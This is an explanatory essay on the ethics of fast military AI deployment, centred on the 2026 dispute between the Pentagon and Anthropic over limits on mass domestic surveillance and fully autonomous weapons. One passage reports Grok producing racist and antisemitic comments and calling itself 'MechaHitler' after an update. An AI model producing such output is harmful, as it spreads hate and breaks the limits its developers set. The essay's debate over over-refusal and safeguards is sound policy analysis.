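# The ethics of deploying AI quickly in defence when safeguards conflict with commercial incentives

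## What the safeguards are, and how the dispute of 2026 began

Armed forces increasingly buy artificial intelligence from companies that built it for civilian customers. The products are mostly large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can summarise intelligence, write software and draft plans. Newer "agentic" versions can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Military customers want the newest versions quickly because an adversary may get them first, and the companies can gain money, access and standing by supplying them. Some of these companies, and some of their engineers, have nonetheless set limits on what a customer may do with the technology. The ethical problem arises when the customer wants a limit removed and most of the commercial reasons favour agreeing.

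Early in 2026, the US Department of Defense ("the Pentagon") demanded that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, drop two limits. The administration has called the department the Department of War since September 2025. Anthropic refused the demand. A day later, the president announced Anthropic's removal from all federal systems, and a rival had an agreement with the Pentagon.

### Where a safeguard can sit

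A safeguard is any rule, technical control, test or human check meant to prevent a harmful use or failure of an AI system. It can be in the supplier's usage policy, the model, the contract or the military's own rules. Its location matters because different people control each of these.

A usage policy is the supplier's written terms on what customers may do with its AI system. Anthropic's policy restricted surveillance, and by September 2025 this had put the company at odds with the administration over the work of agencies such as the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The supplier can tighten or loosen such a policy on its own, and the policy's force depends on the supplier noticing a breach and being willing to lose the customer. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, claims in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company gave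 up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

Other safeguards are part of the product. Developers train a model to decline some requests, such as for help making a nerve agent, and add filters that screen its inputs and outputs. A model's declining is called a refusal, a term best kept for models because companies can also refuse to supply and people can refuse to work. Refusals serve a wider aim called alignment, which is how far an AI system does what its developers and users intend and stays within the limits they set. Alignment failed publicly when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced racist and antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) recalled this episode while reporting that the Pentagon had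 just given xAI a contract. Military customers also have to worry about models that refuse too much, since a model trained to keep the public away from questions about weapons may decline a staff officer's ordinary request. That is probably one reason suppliers build separate versions for government, as Amodei says Anthropic was the first to do for national security customers.

The contract can include the usage policy, narrow it or set it aside. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon had never included fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Mass domestic surveillance means monitoring a country's own residents in bulk, including by analysing data bought from commercial brokers. An "any lawful use" clause lets the military use a system for everything the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier. On Amodei's reading of the law, the clause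 would allow a good part of mass domestic surveillance. He points out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that a capable model can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, at enormous scale.

### The Pentagon's own rules

The customer can also bind itself. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, following the recommendations of an advisory body, the Defense Innovation Board. According to JAIC's *AI Ethical Principles*, an article from what was then the department's AI office, they apply to combat and non-combat functions alike. In short form they are:

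- Responsible: personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and stay answerable for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it within those uses for as long as it is in service.
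- Governable: people can detect unintended consequences, and can switch off a system that misbehaves.

The principle of reliability calls for explicit, well-defined uses, which makes it hard to reconcile with an "any lawful use" clause that sets no limits beyond the law. The Pentagon could answer that it defines the uses internally for each project and that the supplier need not be involved. The strength of that answer depends on how well the internal process works.

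There is some evidence about that process. A 2021 memorandum set out six tenets of "responsible AI" based on the principles, and in October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of how well the department was following them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The sample was small, ten projects out of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps towards following the tenets. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said of the tenets, "It's a memo, right,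 at the end of the day". The department also has few staff to support them. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's implementation plan were incomplete as of April, and that a working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

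Weapons are subject to a firmer rule, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This category includes weapons that an operator is watching and could stop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

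The term at issue in 2026, "fully autonomous weapon", means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Amodei describes these as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely", which looks narrower than the directive's category. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous even if its operator can abort an attack, but Anthropic's limit might not rule out such a weapon.

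Under the directive, the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must leave "commanders and operators" able "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this ambiguity from 2012 when it could have clarified the term. A flexible word has some merit, since a gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a ship leaves less time for deliberation than a drone hunting vehicles, but the standard has no content until an official decides what it requires. It also does not require a person to approve every use of force. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank analysis that predates the new text, the policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop".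 CNAS (2023), also a think tank, noted that the reissue left the human-judgment wording unchanged.

The directive's requirements are procedural. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Among other things, they must verify that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that tests have assessed it under realistic conditions, including an enemy's likely countermeasures, and that it will break off or ask its operator for input if it cannot finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. They must also check that any AI in it is consistent with the five principles and with the department's responsible-AI implementation plan, in which the GAO found 29 efforts unfinished. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, such as supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship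 against a sudden mass of incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive also has limits that matter to a company selling language models. It does not cover surveillance, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons, so a model that sifts intelligence and suggests targets to a planner may well fall outside it.

Because it is policy rather than statute, the department can rewrite it. President Trump ordered a rewrite in a national security memorandum on 5 June 2026. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported a deadline of early September, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described a 90-day mandate and a senator's objections to it. The senator, Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth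 to ask how the Pentagon would protect its own troops and allies if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed commanders' human judgment. A change of wording could have immediate effects because, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in the field.

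The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter that looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates the action. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This does not contradict the new chapter, since the official was describing current practice and the chapter a possible future, but it also does not commit the department to keeping a human in the loop.

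### What a supplier stands to gain or lose

The most obvious commercial incentive is contract revenue. Another is access to other government customers. When xAI won its Pentagon contract in July 2025, it immediately announced a product line called Grok for Government. Companies also fear losing ground to rivals, and the Pentagon adds to that fear because it hired four competing suppliers on the same day, on the same financial terms, and can shift work among them. The last incentive is fear of official retaliation, which can follow disputes unrelated to safeguards. In the summer of 2025, as Albon recalled, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies after the two men fell out in public.

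Some of these incentives favour safeguards. A supplier whose product kills the wrong people will suffer commercially, and publicly announced limits can attract customers and recruits. Anthropic's motives for keeping its limits therefore deserve the same scrutiny as the motives of the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms. Amodei's statement is partly an argument from conscience and partly a list of things the company did first. For all of these companies, a commercial incentive is a reason to be suspicious of their motives, but it doesn't prove what those motives were.

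### From the contracts to the designation

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million depending on the work that followed. The companies were to develop agentic AI workflows for national security missions. Albon reported that the Pentagon did not specify the missions, though it had mentioned intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection. Anthropic was already well established at the Pentagon. Amodei says that it was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and that the military and intelligence agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

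The Pentagon hardened its position in January 2026, the month of a strategy memorandum that promised an "AI-first" fighting force. The department adopted a policy that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says the order implied a reassessment of the department's earlier restraints. Under the policy, Anthropic would have to give up the two exceptions in its contracts. Talks continued into late February, when the Pentagon made what it called its "best and final" offer and set a deadline of Friday 27 February.

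By Amodei's account, it backed the deadline with three threats. The first was to remove Anthropic from its systems. The second was to designate the company a supply chain risk, a government finding that bars a company's products from some or all defence contracts. Amodei wrote that no American company had ever received this designation. The third was to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private companies to serve national defence. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, because one treats Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable. They are less contradictory than he suggested, because a military that depends on a product has more reason to worry about a supplier that can withhold it.

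On Thursday 26 February Amodei answered that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". The company had turned its two exceptions into red lines, uses it declared it would not support at any price. O'Brien (2026), in *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands*, reported that Anthropic was not walking away from the negotiations. Amodei also offered to help with a smooth handover to another provider if the Pentagon preferred one. The Pentagon's tone was harsher, as Nolan (2026) recorded in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*, which describes relations a few hours before the deadline.

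Amodei gave different grounds for the two red lines. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, arguing that it is incompatible with democratic values and that, where it is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with what AI can do. A better model makes this objection stronger. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's systems are not reliable enough and proper oversight does not exist yet, so a better model with better oversight could remove the objection. He allowed that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on their reliability, an offer the Pentagon had not accepted. Neither red line covered the partially autonomous weapons that Ukraine uses, which Amodei called vital, or the use of Claude to help plan operations.

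Three announcements followed within hours of one another on 27 February. Trump posted that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems. Hegseth posted that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon and OpenAI announced an agreement. According to Amodei, OpenAI itself later described the wording of that announcement as confusing.

Accounts of the dispute give different days for the designation because it came in stages. Hegseth's post dates from 27 February. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, a statement published on 5 March, Amodei (2026) wrote that the formal letter had reached Anthropic on 4 March. Only Anthropic has given that date, and the letter confirmed a designation that the Pentagon may have signed somewhat earlier, so it is safest to date the formal act to early March. Amodei read the designation narrowly, as covering the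 use of Claude in direct performance of Pentagon contracts but not defence contractors' other uses of it. He also promised the military continued access at nominal cost during the changeover, because the country was by then engaged in major combat operations, and apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post he had written on 27 February. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### Where people part

People who accept this whole chronology still disagree about what anyone should have done, and they do so on four questions.

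Hegseth has repeatedly dismissed caution about AI tools, according to KJZZ. The new targeting doctrine cites the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances as reasons the force may need completely autonomous systems. Safeguards can lead to deaths if they delay systems that would have saved lives, but rushed deployment can also lead to deaths if the systems fail in ways nobody has tested for.

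Amodei concedes that the military, not a private company, makes military decisions, and insists that his red lines concern broad areas of use rather than operations. With its demand, the Pentagon in effect denies that a supplier may set even such broad limits on lawful use.

What a refusal to supply achieves depends partly on replaceability, the likelihood that if one person or company refuses to do a job, another will do it. This is a practical concern as well as a theoretical one, since OpenAI's agreement came the day after Anthropic's statement. Engineers inside these companies face a version of the same problem. They can protest from inside the organisation or leave it, options that the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit.

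Finally, the limits may not last. A supplier can amend its usage policy, and the parties can renegotiate a contract. The Pentagon's directive was due for a rewrite within months of the dispute, and one of Anthropic's two red lines rests largely on a judgment that AI is not yet reliable enough, which the company expects to change as the technology improves.

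## The case for deploying quickly

In an AI strategy memorandum issued on 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon's senior leaders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Amodei published his objection to fully autonomous weapons seven weeks later.

There are several arguments behind that sentence. Some are reasons to deploy soon, while others are only reasons to deploy eventually, once a system works.

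### What the January memorandum orders

Hegseth starts from the premise that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future. In a race "speed wins", so the department should measure how fast it learns and how widely it adopts new tools. His main orders are:

- The Chief Digital and AI Office must arrange with vendors for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. This becomes a "primary procurement criterion".
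- The same office must set deployment-speed metrics for seven "Pace-Setting Projects" and report on them every month.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive non-statutory requirements, meaning rules that Congress has not written into law.
- Officials must eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, test and evaluation, certification and contracting, and must weigh risks "as if we were at war".

The last order is ambiguous. A blocker to testing could be a shortage of test sites, in which case Hegseth wanted faster testing, or the testing requirement itself. He did not clear this up in a speech at SpaceX three days later. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quotes him as saying that barriers to "test and evaluation and contracting are now treated as operational risks".

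On a plain reading of its remit, the board could waive either the tenets of responsible AI or the senior reviews of autonomous weapons, since both are department policy. But Hegseth names neither, and the weapons directive has its own waiver procedure, which may take precedence.

The law firm Holland & Knight warned contractors in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* that the Pentagon might now choose suppliers partly by how often they update their models and how willing they are to support every lawful military use. The firm expected this to create tension with common commercial safeguards. The "any lawful use" order comes from the same memorandum but concerns authority more than speed.

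Critics have focused on what the department will measure. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy defines success as the rate of adoption and ignores reliability and performance. The objection is partly unfair, because Hegseth also ordered metrics for "mission impact" and a ranking of projects by both speed and impact, but none of the metrics he ordered counts errors.

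The claim about risk compares the harm from delay with the harm from deploying after less testing, and both vary from one system to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system would save ten lives a month and that further testing would delay it by two months. The delay would lead to twenty deaths. The testing would still be worth doing if it averted more than twenty deaths in expectation, for example through a one-in-ten chance of catching a fault that would kill more than two hundred people. Hegseth claims that delay usually does more harm, and the memorandum applies this ranking to both GenAI.mil and Agent Network. The ranking is plausible for GenAI.mil, which gives some three million staff access to commercial chatbots. It is much less obvious for Agent Network, which covers battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the sequence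 of steps from finding a target to striking it.

The Pentagon has also struggled to meet its own deadlines. Hegseth said in his January speech that Grok would go live on GenAI.mil that month, but *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported the announcement of its arrival on 31 August. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the department also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the Pace-Setting Projects and has not commented on their status. Kane and Chaudhry think the removal of old barriers was overdue but insufficient, because the department still lacks the staff, policies and infrastructure to absorb what it buys. At the end of October, the Pentagon was still trying to identify obstacles. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*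 describes a new study of what it would take, technically and legally, to bring commercial AI into classified environments. None of this refutes the moral case for speed, but it suggests that rules were only part of what slowed the department down.

The official position has changed somewhat since January. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June document that ordered the rewrite of the weapons directive, directs agencies to make frontier models available "without delay" but also requires "rigorous" testing and evaluation. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from governance first to speed first, whereas Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a retreat from the administration's earlier hands-off policy. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and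 Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, a former responsible-AI chief at the National Security Agency, says the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. The text is compatible with all three readings because it orders both speed and testing but gives no rule for when they conflict.

Kane and Chaudhry complain that the June memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it. This is a little harsh, since the president gave the defence secretary and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods, and asked for plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the funds. But he did not require the methods to be ready before the models arrive.

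### A rival will field it anyway

Proponents of the argument from rivalry hold that AI will give a large military advantage to whoever uses it well, and that hostile states will field it whatever the United States does. They conclude that American restraint would deny the United States the technology without preventing its use in war. They also hold that being the weaker side in such a war would be worse than living with the faults of systems fielded early.

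This argument has had support in both parties. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) spoke of "an age of strategic competition" when he presented the Biden administration's memorandum on military AI, which Trump's June document replaced. The White House now adds that competitors deploy their systems with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. The second step of the argument has some support in cyber operations. Klare reports that a former Pentagon official thinks China may be closer than many American policymakers hope to a model of the class of Anthropic's Mythos, which is very good at finding flaws in software.

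The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* gives a fuller version of the argument, from a closed-door debate between two teams of Harvard students. The team defending the administration's strategy held that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk, and that an imperfect strategy now is better than a perfect one later. The opposing team replied that winning a race is not a strategy, and that capabilities could grow faster than institutions' ability to govern them. Both teams accepted that rapid development matters, but they did not reach a consensus. The teams argued their positions as an exercise, so the debate is a good source for the arguments but not evidence of what experts believe.

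The second step applies a version of replaceability to states. It gives a state a strong reason to acquire the technology, or at least a defence against it, before a rival can use it. How quickly the state must move depends on how close the rival is and how long a lead would last. If the rival catches up in a few months, the state that rushed has gained only that time and is left with faults it did not stop to find. But even a few weeks could matter if a small lead lets one side disable the other's defences.

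The argument supports speed only relative to a rival's progress. It cannot by itself show that 30 days is the right interval and 90 days is too long. It also assumes that the rival's pace is fixed, but a rival may be cutting its own tests because it sees the United States doing so.

### Visible strength deters war

Deterrence gives the case for speed a more attractive moral basis, because a weapon that deters an attack does good without being fired. The argument is that governments start wars they expect to win with acceptable losses, that an opponent's evident superiority in AI makes them less confident of winning, and that fielding AI early therefore prevents some wars. If the argument is right, early deployment also saves the lives of the adversary's soldiers and civilians.

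In the Belfer Center debate, the team defending the strategy called first-mover advantage the most effective method of deterrence. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University, describes American leadership in AI as a force multiplier at home and a signal to other countries.

A signal has to be visible and credible, which is harder with software than with an aircraft carrier. An adversary cannot easily see which model is running on a classified network or how much staff work has improved, but it can see public failures. A force known for buying models before testing them may look less formidable than one that buys them later and demonstrates that they work. A rapid build-up could also lead to escalation, a danger also raised in the debate, because a government that expects to be much weaker in two years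 has a reason to act now.

Deterrence is therefore a stronger reason to deploy proven systems than to deploy systems early. It is a reason to deploy quickly when an adversary is close to deciding on an attack and a new system could change that decision in time.

### Soldiers should not face needless risk

A third argument comes from the ethics of drones. Strawser (2010), in *Moral predators*, argued that a military has a duty to use uninhabited aircraft in place of crewed ones when it can. As the summary by the Control Systems Technology Group's *Moral Predators* puts it, their use can be ethically obligatory as well as permissible. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

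1. Someone who orders another person to pursue a good goal must not expose that person to lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that no safer means could.
2. For some missions, an uninhabited aircraft achieves the goal as well as a crewed one, with no pilot in danger.
3. For those missions, the military must therefore use the uninhabited aircraft.

Strawser asks what could justify putting a pilot in danger for no benefit, whereas many people feel that killing from a safe distance needs a special defence. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes him describing the drone as the latest step in a long history of moving the warrior farther from his enemy. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites estimates that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in the war in Ukraine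 and notes that remote strikes reduce the danger to aircrews.

Two conditions limit the duty. The first is the "good goal", which in war means a just cause pursued by just means. The obligation to keep soldiers out of danger looks less compelling if their orders serve an unjust objective (The Brooklyn Rail, 2016). A state fighting an unjust war should stop fighting it, and safer equipment may make that less likely by reducing the state's casualties.

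The second condition is that the safer means must be as capable. That has to include telling civilians from combatants, because a drone that spares its pilot but hits more bystanders has moved the risk onto other people. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) defends the use of some autonomous weapons and makes the fair redistribution of risk the central moral test. By that standard, a fall in total deaths would not be enough if civilians bore the added risk.

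Strawser's duty becomes an argument for speed only once a system meets both conditions, because every month of delay then exposes soldiers to danger that the state could have spared them. A military finds out through testing whether a system meets those conditions. The duty also applies to fewer systems than its use in the general case for AI suggests. Strawser wrote about aircraft that keep pilots out of the line of fire by replacing them. A language model that drafts a plan or sorts intelligence doesn't remove anyone from danger, though it may protect soldiers indirectly if the plan is better.

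### Better information can spare civilians

The White House also claims that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". The roboticist Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the fullest version of this argument, applied to autonomous weapons, in research that the US Army partly funded.

Arkin's first premise in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* is that people behave badly in war. He cites a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office, in which about 10% reported mistreating noncombatants and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. His second premise is that a machine can lack some of the causes of such behaviour. It need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no anger or fear, and it can combine data from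 more sensors than a person can follow. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to interpret new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin says this probably contributed to the American cruiser Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

The third premise is that a machine only has to be better than the human soldiers who would otherwise do the job, not perfect. If it is better, using it saves civilian lives and may be a moral duty. Opponents of military AI sometimes skip the comparison with actual soldiers, which is fairer than a comparison with an ideal.

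But Arkin's conclusions about timing were nearly the opposite of Hegseth's. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he thought that machines could reach the standard "but not soon and not easily", and then mostly in narrow, well-defined situations. The unsolved problems he listed included telling targets apart in the field and recognising people who are out of the fight because they have surrendered or been wounded. He wanted a "restricted, careful and graded introduction" of such weapons, opposed "haphazard deployments", and supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards. Arkin wrote elsewhere that if the technology cannot reduce harm to civilians, "then indeed it should be banned".

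AI has improved greatly since Arkin wrote more than a decade ago, as a supporter of speed could point out, and this makes his standard look more attainable. Showing that any given system meets the standard would still require testing that system in the kind of situation where the military means to use it.

The argument also changes when the system is a language model that advises people. Arkin hoped that machines would avoid people's tendency to see what they expect. Kane and Chaudhry point out that operators can defer too readily to a model that gives fluent recommendations with exact coordinates and ranked targets. This tendency, known as automation bias, is another way for human error to enter the decision.

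Faster targeting may also lead to more strikes instead of more careful ones. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. AI could make each strike more accurate and still increase civilian deaths if the number of strikes grew by more than accuracy improved. Greater precision is a good reason to adopt a system only after the system has been proven to work.

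### Systems improve only through use

Tests cannot cover everything users will do. People in the field discover faults and find uses that the designers missed, so a military that starts earlier will have a better system later. Hegseth relies heavily on this argument in his memorandum. He calls for giving operators AI, gathering feedback "within days not years", sending out updates faster than the enemy can adapt, and treating failure as a way to learn faster.

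According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, a Pentagon team worked from a tent at Fort Campbell alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division and built an AI agent that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Another of its tools cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These figures come from the officer who leads the team, and they don't measure the quality of the results. Still, the developers probably could not have built these tools as well from an office far away.

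This argument supports speed most directly, because the benefit comes only from deploying the system. However, it assumes that someone notices and reports the errors, that someone else fixes the system, and that the harm done in the meantime is acceptable. These assumptions are reasonable for a tool that fills in reports, where the person who asked for the report can see that it is wrong. They are less reasonable for a mistaken strike, because the people who know that a building held a family and not a command post are often on the ground and have no contact with the people who use the software.

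Users may also fail to report the problems they do notice. In the survey that Arkin cites, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. The survey is twenty years old and asked about people, and software may be easier to report than a friend. But when an operator has approved a model's bad recommendation, reporting the model also means reporting the operator. The GAO's findings on monitoring after deployment suggest that the next stage also has a weakness.

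The 30-day rule could hinder learning, because users discover a model's weaknesses gradually and some of that knowledge loses its value when the department replaces the model. Kane and Chaudhry add that operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and that they bypass systems they do not trust. Rushed deployment can therefore reduce actual use even as the number of installed models rises.

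The Pentagon has combined speed with checks in software development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that encourages the use of AI to write software faster but requires developers to treat the resulting code as unverified. The code must go through review and security testing at least similar to what hand-written code gets, and a person must approve changes to anything critical to safety or security. This suits software because a reviewer can usually find a fault before the code runs. It also fits the argument for learning through early deployment, since the department can start where mistakes do little harm and move to riskier uses as evidence accumulates.

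### What technology companies owe the state

While the arguments so far concern governments, *The Technological Republic*, by Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska, addresses technology companies. It argues that Silicon Valley could not have risen without the country that sheltered it, and that its engineers should repay this debt by helping to defend the nation. Palantir's 22-point summary, *The Technological Republic, in brief*, calls this a "moral debt" and an "affirmative obligation". Fortune (2026) reported in April that the company's post of these points had 32 million views. A sympathetic review in Quillette (2025) says the book extends an earlier criticism of Google by the investor Peter Thiel, who accused such companies of a parochialism that was weakening the United States against its rivals.

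Karp's argument has some merit. A company that relies on a country's courts, universities and armed forces, but treats all defence work as beneath it, leaves others to protect it. Karp also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since Palantir sells software to the military, just as Anthropic has a commercial interest in a reputation for safety.

The debt is harder to define than the summary suggests, because companies already repay some of it through taxes, and a debt to a country is not obviously a debt to whichever administration is in office. The Libertarian Institute's *A Palantir Manifesto* goes much further and calls the book a blueprint for a "high-tech Leviathan", but it rejects the state's claims in general more than it answers Karp.

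Even if engineers have an obligation to take part in national defence, that does not determine whether a model should arrive after 30 days or 90. An engineer who owes the country good work presumably also owes it a warning when a product is not ready. UTS's *Palintir CEO talks morals* (2025) quotes a passage in which Karp and Zamiska want engineers to help answer the questions "what are our values, and for what do we stand?" It would be odd to ask engineers for answers and then object when some of them name uses they won't support. Karp's argument is strongest against companies that refuse all military work, and none of the four AI suppliers that the Pentagon hired in July 2025 was doing that.

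## The case for putting safeguards first

In arguing for safeguards, Anthropic objected to only two military uses of AI and wanted to keep supplying the military. It had a different kind of reason for each objection, and how long each limit should last depends on the kind of reason behind it.

### "Not yet" and "never"

A "not yet" limit rests on a problem that can be fixed, such as how often a system makes mistakes, and it should lapse once the problem is fixed. A "never" limit rests on a right that a better system would violate just as much. The test is whether the objection would remain if the system worked perfectly. A perfect autonomous weapon would hit only lawful targets, so an objection about mistaken killings would disappear. An objection to government surveillance would remain, because a perfect system would give the government an accurate file on every resident, which is what the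 objector fears.

By this test, the statement that Amodei published on 26 February 2026 contains one limit of each kind. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons depends on how well the software works, but his objection to mass domestic surveillance does not. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gave the same grounds a day later and called mass surveillance of Americans a violation of fundamental rights. In an interview that day, Amodei said more bluntly that Anthropic was "not categorically against" fully autonomous weapons, but that surveillance was something "we can rule out" (CBS News: *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

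Amodei's conditions for lifting the weapons limit include oversight as well as reliability, and a better model cannot supply the oversight. He asked CBS News to imagine ten million drones under the control of one person or a small group, and said the country needs to discuss "who is holding the button and who can say no". In the same interview, he listed among "fundamental principles" the right of officers to make decisions about war themselves and not hand them over completely to a machine. That is a reason never to allow fully autonomous weapons, and it fits badly with his view that the country may one day need them. Neither written statement repeats this principle, so the company's position is more fairly read as "not yet" than as "never".

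The surveillance limit protects only Americans, and Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence. If bulk monitoring violates a fundamental right, one can fairly ask why foreigners lack that right. The best defence is probably that a government can arrest and prosecute its own residents and needs their votes, so files on all of them give it a power it does not have over people abroad.

Anthropic also said that no punishment would change its position on either use. This is consistent even if a limit only means "not yet", because pressure from a customer is not evidence that a weapon works.

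### How reliable is reliable enough

A weapon that misidentifies targets endangers nearby soldiers as well as civilians. Amodei made this argument, but his company, Anthropic, gains from a reputation for caution, so Jack Shanahan's view is more useful evidence. Shanahan, a retired general, was closely involved in Project Maven, the Pentagon AI project that Google left after its employees protested. In comments quoted by Fortune (2026), he was more sympathetic to Anthropic than he had been to Google in 2018, and called large language models "not ready for prime time in national security settings". He wrote that in February 2026, and his judgment may not hold for newer models.

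Supporters of speed reply that testing never ends, and an open-ended demand for reliability would indeed let a supplier refuse for ever. Simpson and Müller propose a standard for when to stop. A military may use autonomous weapons only if a force that includes them poses a lower risk of unjust death to civilians on the other side than an all-human force would, and only if that risk is as low as the technology allows. They compare these civilians to villagers living below a new dam, who are better off despite the risk that it will burst if it prevents floods that would have drowned more of them.

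Their standard considers more than the number of deaths. They start from an example by the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so 40 deaths are expected.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for all | 20 |
| Shift risk onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
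| Remove risk for half, halve it for the rest | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |

Shifting risk onto a minority causes fewer deaths than halving everyone's risk, but it is objectionable because it benefits everyone else by making a million people five times as likely to die. A policy that reduces everyone's risk by unequal amounts is acceptable because everyone is still safer than before. Autonomous weapons resemble this policy if they remove the risk to one side's soldiers and also reduce the risk to the other side's civilians.

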